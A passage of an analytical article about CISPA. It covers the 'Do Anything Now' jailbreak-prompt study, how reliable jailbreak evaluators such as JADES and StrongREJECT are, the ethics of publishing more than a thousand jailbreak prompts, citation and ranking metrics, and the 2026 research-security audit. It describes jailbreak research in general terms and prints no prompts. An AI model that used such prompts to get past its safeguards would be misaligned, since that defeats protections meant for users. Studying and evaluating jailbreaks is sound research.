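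JADES's accuracy also depends on the setup. When the group used GPT-4.1 for most of the steps, the model often refused to handle the harmful material, and the resulting verdicts agreed poorly with those of the original version. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also ranked JADES first among the judges it tested, but with 92.3% accuracy on the same 400 responses, compared with 98.5% in the JADES paper. StrongREJECT came second and had one of the lowest rates of mistaking failed jailbreaks for successes, whereas in the JADES paper it had one of the highest.

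Researchers still have no agreed standard for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack and model. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues blame inconsistent criteria for unreliable success rates and propose another method, which extracts the relevant evidence from a response before judging it. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares its approach with StrongREJECT and JADES, including a version of JADES that checks facts against Wikipedia.

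### The ethics of publishing the prompts

Shen's group released the prompts as a public dataset, so anyone looking for a jailbreak prompt can find more than a thousand in one place. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the dataset under the permissive MIT licence, with a copy on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help people misuse language models, but argue that it matters more to make developers and researchers aware of the problem so that they can build better safeguards. They reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the developer of Vicuna, had acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team was also investigating. They do not list Google, whose PaLM 2 they had tested, among the recipients. To protect the people who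 had posted the prompts, they anonymised the dataset and did not try to identify anyone.

The case for publishing the prompts is strongest for those from Reddit and open websites, which anyone could already find. It is weaker for those from Discord, where readers needed an invitation and some users were trying to keep their prompts from spreading. Half of the 16 highly effective prompts from the smaller communities came from Discord, and publishing such prompts makes them easier both to block and to use.

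It is hard to tell which effect was larger. OpenAI's safeguard appeared three months after the first preprint, but the company did not disclose it, so outsiders cannot know whether the study contributed. The Prompt-Guard results suggest that developers can block known prompts with few resources, though the DeepSeek-V3 results suggest that some do not.

The group had promised to update the collection twice a year. When OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, checked the repository in mid-2026, it recorded no changes after December 2024. More than 3,700 users had bookmarked the repository by then.

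## CISPA's citation record, conference ranking and the 2026 audit

### Citation counts

*Do Anything Now*, a jailbreak study by Shen, Backes, Zhang and two others, is at the top of *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, an online list of papers from the leading security conferences. The list compares each paper's Google Scholar citation count with the average for papers from the same year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. In January 2025 the study had 372 citations, 10,128% above the 2024 average of about 3.6.

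The table shows citation counts for this paper and some related ones. The counts were recorded between December 2024 and February 2025, so they are nearly two years old.

| Paper | Conference year | Citations | Multiple of the year's average | Place | Authors from Saarbrücken discussed here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Anything Now* | 2024 | 372 | 102 | 1 | Shen, Backes, Zhang |
| *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* | 2017 | 5,244 | 35 | 10 | None |
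| *Image-Perfect Imperfections* | 2024 | 118 | 32 | 13 | Backes, Zhang |
| *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* | 2022 | 668 | 25 | 22 | None |
| *MGTBench* | 2024 | 85 | 23 | 26 | Shen, He, Backes, Zhang |
| *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* | 2023 | 183 | 14 | 71 | Salem, by then at Microsoft |

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* is about how text-to-image models change from one version to the next, and *MGTBench* is a benchmark for detecting machine-written text.

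The jailbreak study ranks first largely because the list dates it to 2024, when the final version appeared at a conference, although the preprint had been collecting citations since August 2023. The 2023 papers from the conferences the list covers averaged about 13 citations. Compared with those papers, the jailbreak study would have 28 times the average and rank about 19th, if nothing else on the list changed. That would still be a very high rank for a paper whose first author was a doctoral student.

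Salem's highest entry is the paper from his time at Microsoft, so *ML-Leaks*, his 2019 study of membership inference, ranks lower or is not on the list. Since the average 2019 paper had about 100 citations, *ML-Leaks* must have had fewer than about 1,400. The paper by Shokri and colleagues that it built on had 5,244. Backes is an author of two of the first 25 papers on the list, and Nicholas Carlini, whose group challenged the usual way of measuring membership inference attacks, is an author of five.

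A citation doesn't imply agreement. Carlini and colleagues, for example, cite the attack by Shokri's group to criticise it. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, because anyone who uses the jailbreak prompts from *Do Anything Now* as test material will cite the paper whether or not its reported success rates were right.

Citation counts are even less useful for dividing credit. *Do Anything Now* has five authors, and each can list all 372 of its citations on Google Scholar. Zhang is also an author of every paper in the table that Backes co-wrote, so the counts cannot separate their influence.

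### CISPA's place in CSRankings

CISPA's main claim to international standing rests on a count of papers, not citations. According to CISPA's *Conference Contributions*, the centre is the world's leading institution in computer security on CSRankings. CISPA doesn't give the date of this ranking or say which region, years and fields were compared. The ranking depends on these settings, which users of the site choose.

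Berger's *Computer Science Rankings* ranks institutions by their faculty's papers at selective conferences. Each paper is worth one point, split equally among its authors. An institution receives the shares of authors on its faculty list. The shares of students, postdocs and people at unlisted institutions are not credited to any institution.

*Do Anything Now* has five authors. Two of them, Backes and Zhang, were CISPA faculty, so the paper earns CISPA 2/5 of a point. Shen, the first author, adds nothing to the score because she was a doctoral student. A paper by one CISPA professor and one student would earn more, 1/2 of a point, regardless of how often it was cited.

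For a single field such as security, the site adds up these fractions. If a user selects several fields, the site combines their totals with a geometric mean, which favours institutions that publish in all of them. A specialised centre like CISPA therefore ranks highest when the user selects security alone.

By default, the security score covers three conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. *ML-Leaks* appeared at NDSS, so it does not count toward CISPA's score unless users add that conference.

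CISPA's own figures count whole papers. In 2025, the latest year it lists, CISPA had 68 papers at the top four security conferences: 27 at USENIX Security, 15 at IEEE S&P, 15 at ACM CCS and 11 at NDSS. Its CSRankings score for the same papers would be much lower, since most security papers have several authors, many of whom are not faculty.

CISPA's size helps its ranking a great deal, because CSRankings adds up an institution's papers without dividing by the number of faculty. CISPA had hired 40 faculty by May 2025, most of them for security and neighbouring subjects, while a university department of that size would usually have to cover all of computer science. CISPA's 68 papers come to 1.7 per faculty member, although some of the 40 faculty work mainly in other fields. First place shows that Backes built a very large and productive security centre, but it is weaker evidence that the average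 researcher there is better than one at a smaller institution.

CISPA lists 40 papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2025 (17 at NeurIPS, 13 at ICLR and 10 at ICML), a third of the 121 papers it reports for nine conferences. These 40 do not count towards its security score, because CSRankings assigns papers to fields by conference, not subject. *Do Anything Now* counts as security research but would have counted as machine learning if it had appeared at NeurIPS. CISPA does not break down its 68 security papers by subject, so it is unclear how many concern machine learning.

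When faculty members move, CSRankings moves their whole publication record with them. CISPA gained from this rule when it hired Michael Schwarz, who had helped to discover Spectre and Meltdown, two famous flaws in computer processors, while he was at Graz University of Technology. The Spectre and Meltdown papers have 12 authors each, so each paper gave CISPA 1/12 of a point.

The rule will lower CISPA's score once the site removes Backes from the centre's list. *Do Anything Now* will then earn CISPA 1/5 of a point instead of 2/5. The three papers in the table that he co-wrote with Zhang will together fall from 1.3 points to 0.65. If Backes joins another listed institution, that institution will receive the difference, including credit for work that CISPA paid for. Berger's publication data from July 2026 predate Backes's departure.

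### From the first report to Backes's departure

On 18 June 2026, the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* published serious allegations about research security at CISPA. They concerned cooperation, joint publications and research visits involving institutions in China, according to *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions that Green members of the German parliament put to the government in August. *Forschungsministerium verlangt Aufklärung von Cispa* (2026), a news item from 19 June, reports that the research ministry promised a quick investigation.

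Asar and colleagues infer from one of the ministry's earlier answers that security agencies had warned it about CISPA in 2023. The ministry reportedly then asked the centre for a research security strategy, which CISPA first presented to its supervisory board on 10 June 2026. Eight days earlier, the ministry had raised the prospect of about €45 million a year in additional funding. The Greens wanted to know what the ministry had done since 2023, and whether the auditors would also examine the ministry's supervision of the centre.

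CISPA's shareholders met on 22 June, ordered an external special audit, and released Backes from his operational duties until it was complete. CISPA's *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026) describes the release as a temporary and revocable step to rule out any appearance of a conflict of interest. Backes formally remained scientific director and, according to the statement, supported the decision and welcomed the audit.

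According to the Greens, the centre's cooperation with China was suspended the same day. A forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG was to investigate whether knowledge had improperly reached China. In July, Deutschlandfunk's *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026) reported an allegation that some researchers at the centre had links to Chinese universities close to the military.

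The research minister, Dorothee Bär, presented the first results on 23 September. She told members of parliament that an outflow of security-relevant findings had been possible at any time but could currently be neither confirmed nor ruled out, according to the Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026) noted that the full report remained confidential.

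*CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) summarises what became public about the audit. The auditors found failings in both research security and management. Jan Martin Wiarda, a journalist who covers German research policy, reported that the centre's organisation and safeguards "in no way" met the need to protect trade secrets from unauthorised disclosure abroad. He also stressed that there was no proof that any information had leaked.

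Wiarda's and Bär's readings are compatible, but they leave different impressions. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone at CISPA passed on protected knowledge. But finding no leak is less reassuring at a centre with poor safeguards, because poor safeguards may also leave fewer traces for auditors to find. How reassuring it is here depends on which records KPMG could check, and outsiders cannot judge that without the report.

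On 24 September, the day after Bär's presentation, Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported that Backes was leaving the centre. The timing links his departure to the audit but does not show which failings the auditors attributed to him personally. He had run CISPA since its foundation, so he was responsible for its management, while the ministry and the supervisory board were responsible for oversight.

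Backes responded on LinkedIn. In the passage that Henschel and colleagues quote, he argues that the primary goal of science is to exchange information within collaborations that researchers have deliberately entered. He considers such exchange a feature, not a fault or a violation.

This answers some of the criticism well, because the papers on membership inference, backdoors and jailbreaks are public and a foreign military can read them without having anyone in Saarbrücken. But the auditors' criticism, as Wiarda reports it, was about trade secrets and unauthorised disclosure. Security researchers also handle information that is sensitive for a limited time, such as a flaw the manufacturer has not yet fixed, so a centre that publishes nearly everything it does may still need to control who sees such material first.

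The federal government and Saarland are now reorganising CISPA. Henschel and colleagues cite Markus Weißkopf of the news service Research.Table, who expects power to move from the centre's management to its shareholders, and so to politicians. Ronzheimer (2026) reports in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker* that parliament's research committee discussed the case behind closed doors on 7 October and that the opposition criticised the secrecy. The audit cost the federal government about €1.7 million, as *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026) reported on 25 November.

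### Recruitment and research security

The Greens asked in their sixth question what selection process had led to a "Backes research group" in which 18 of 19 members were scientists from China. The figure is a premise of their question, not a finding of the audit. *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions from the far-right AfD, gives the same numbers for an unnamed group and cites a 22 June report on the website of the newspaper *Die Zeit*. It describes the members as "of Chinese origin", which is not the same as coming from China or holding Chinese citizenship. Neither document explains who counted as a member or when the count was made.

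On 17 September, the Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026) reported that the government had declined to give further details about a possible outflow of knowledge so as not to pre-empt the unfinished audit.

Even if the figure is right, it is not evidence against anyone in the group. In its questions, the AfD cites a 2017 Chinese law that can oblige citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services, and the Greens raise the same obligation. That obligation is a reason for a research centre to protect sensitive material and shield its staff from pressure. It does not help identify which people are a risk, because it applies equally to every Chinese citizen, including the great majority who will never receive such a request.

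Other questions from the Greens would be more useful for assessing risk. They asked whether Chinese state programmes had funded research at CISPA, and on what terms. They asked how many researchers had scholarships from the China Scholarship Council and how CISPA dealt with possible conflicts of interest. The council is a state body whose rules, according to the Greens, require loyalty to the state. They also asked whether anyone had checked sensitive joint publications against export control law. The sensitive subjects they listed included the manipulation of AI models, backdoors and flaws in firmware, the built-in software that controls a device.

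The first two of these subjects are central to the research that made Backes's group known in machine learning, so a strict system of checks would affect this field more than most. This does not mean that any particular paper broke a rule. Attack research is also hard to classify, because a paper on backdoors, like the collection of jailbreak prompts, can help both defenders and attackers.

In June, Marc Henrichmann, the Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing the intelligence services, told *Handelsblatt* that it would be a security matter of the highest priority if researchers connected to the Chinese military were involved in a state-funded institute's work on vulnerabilities and attacks on AI. osna.fm's *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns* repeats his remarks. Publishing the research does not fully address this concern,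 because people who work on a project also learn techniques and see failed attempts that never reach the paper.

But research centres recruit internationally in large part for the same kind of learning. Saarland has only about a million inhabitants, and a centre there could hardly have hired so many faculty and reached the top of a world ranking by recruiting locally. Backes recruited Zhang, for example, from Luxembourg. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *What Does the CISPA Case Tell Us About Research Security* (2026) acknowledges that international partnerships have contributed significantly to scientific progress, and presents the problem as how to keep them while protecting sensitive knowledge. Alicia Hennig, the China specialist the institute interviewed, sees some inertia in dealing with these risks, especially in academia, where open science is still the dominant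 ideal.

The consequences may reach beyond Saarbrücken. Politicians from the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and the Greens called for a nationwide review of research security, according to *Politiker fordern Sicherheitschecks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026). By early October an unpublished ten-point plan for stricter rules was circulating. Wiarda, as quoted by Henschel and colleagues, called the plan an attack on research organisations' institutional autonomy and argued that it contradicted the 2025 recommendations of the German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments.

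Before the case, in December 2025, the European Commission adopted binding rules for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The rules limit or exclude the participation of institutions based in China in several parts of the programme, including health research, as the Greens explain in a preface reprinted in the German government's *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China* (2026). The restrictions depend on where an institution is based, not on the nationality of the researchers a European centre employs.
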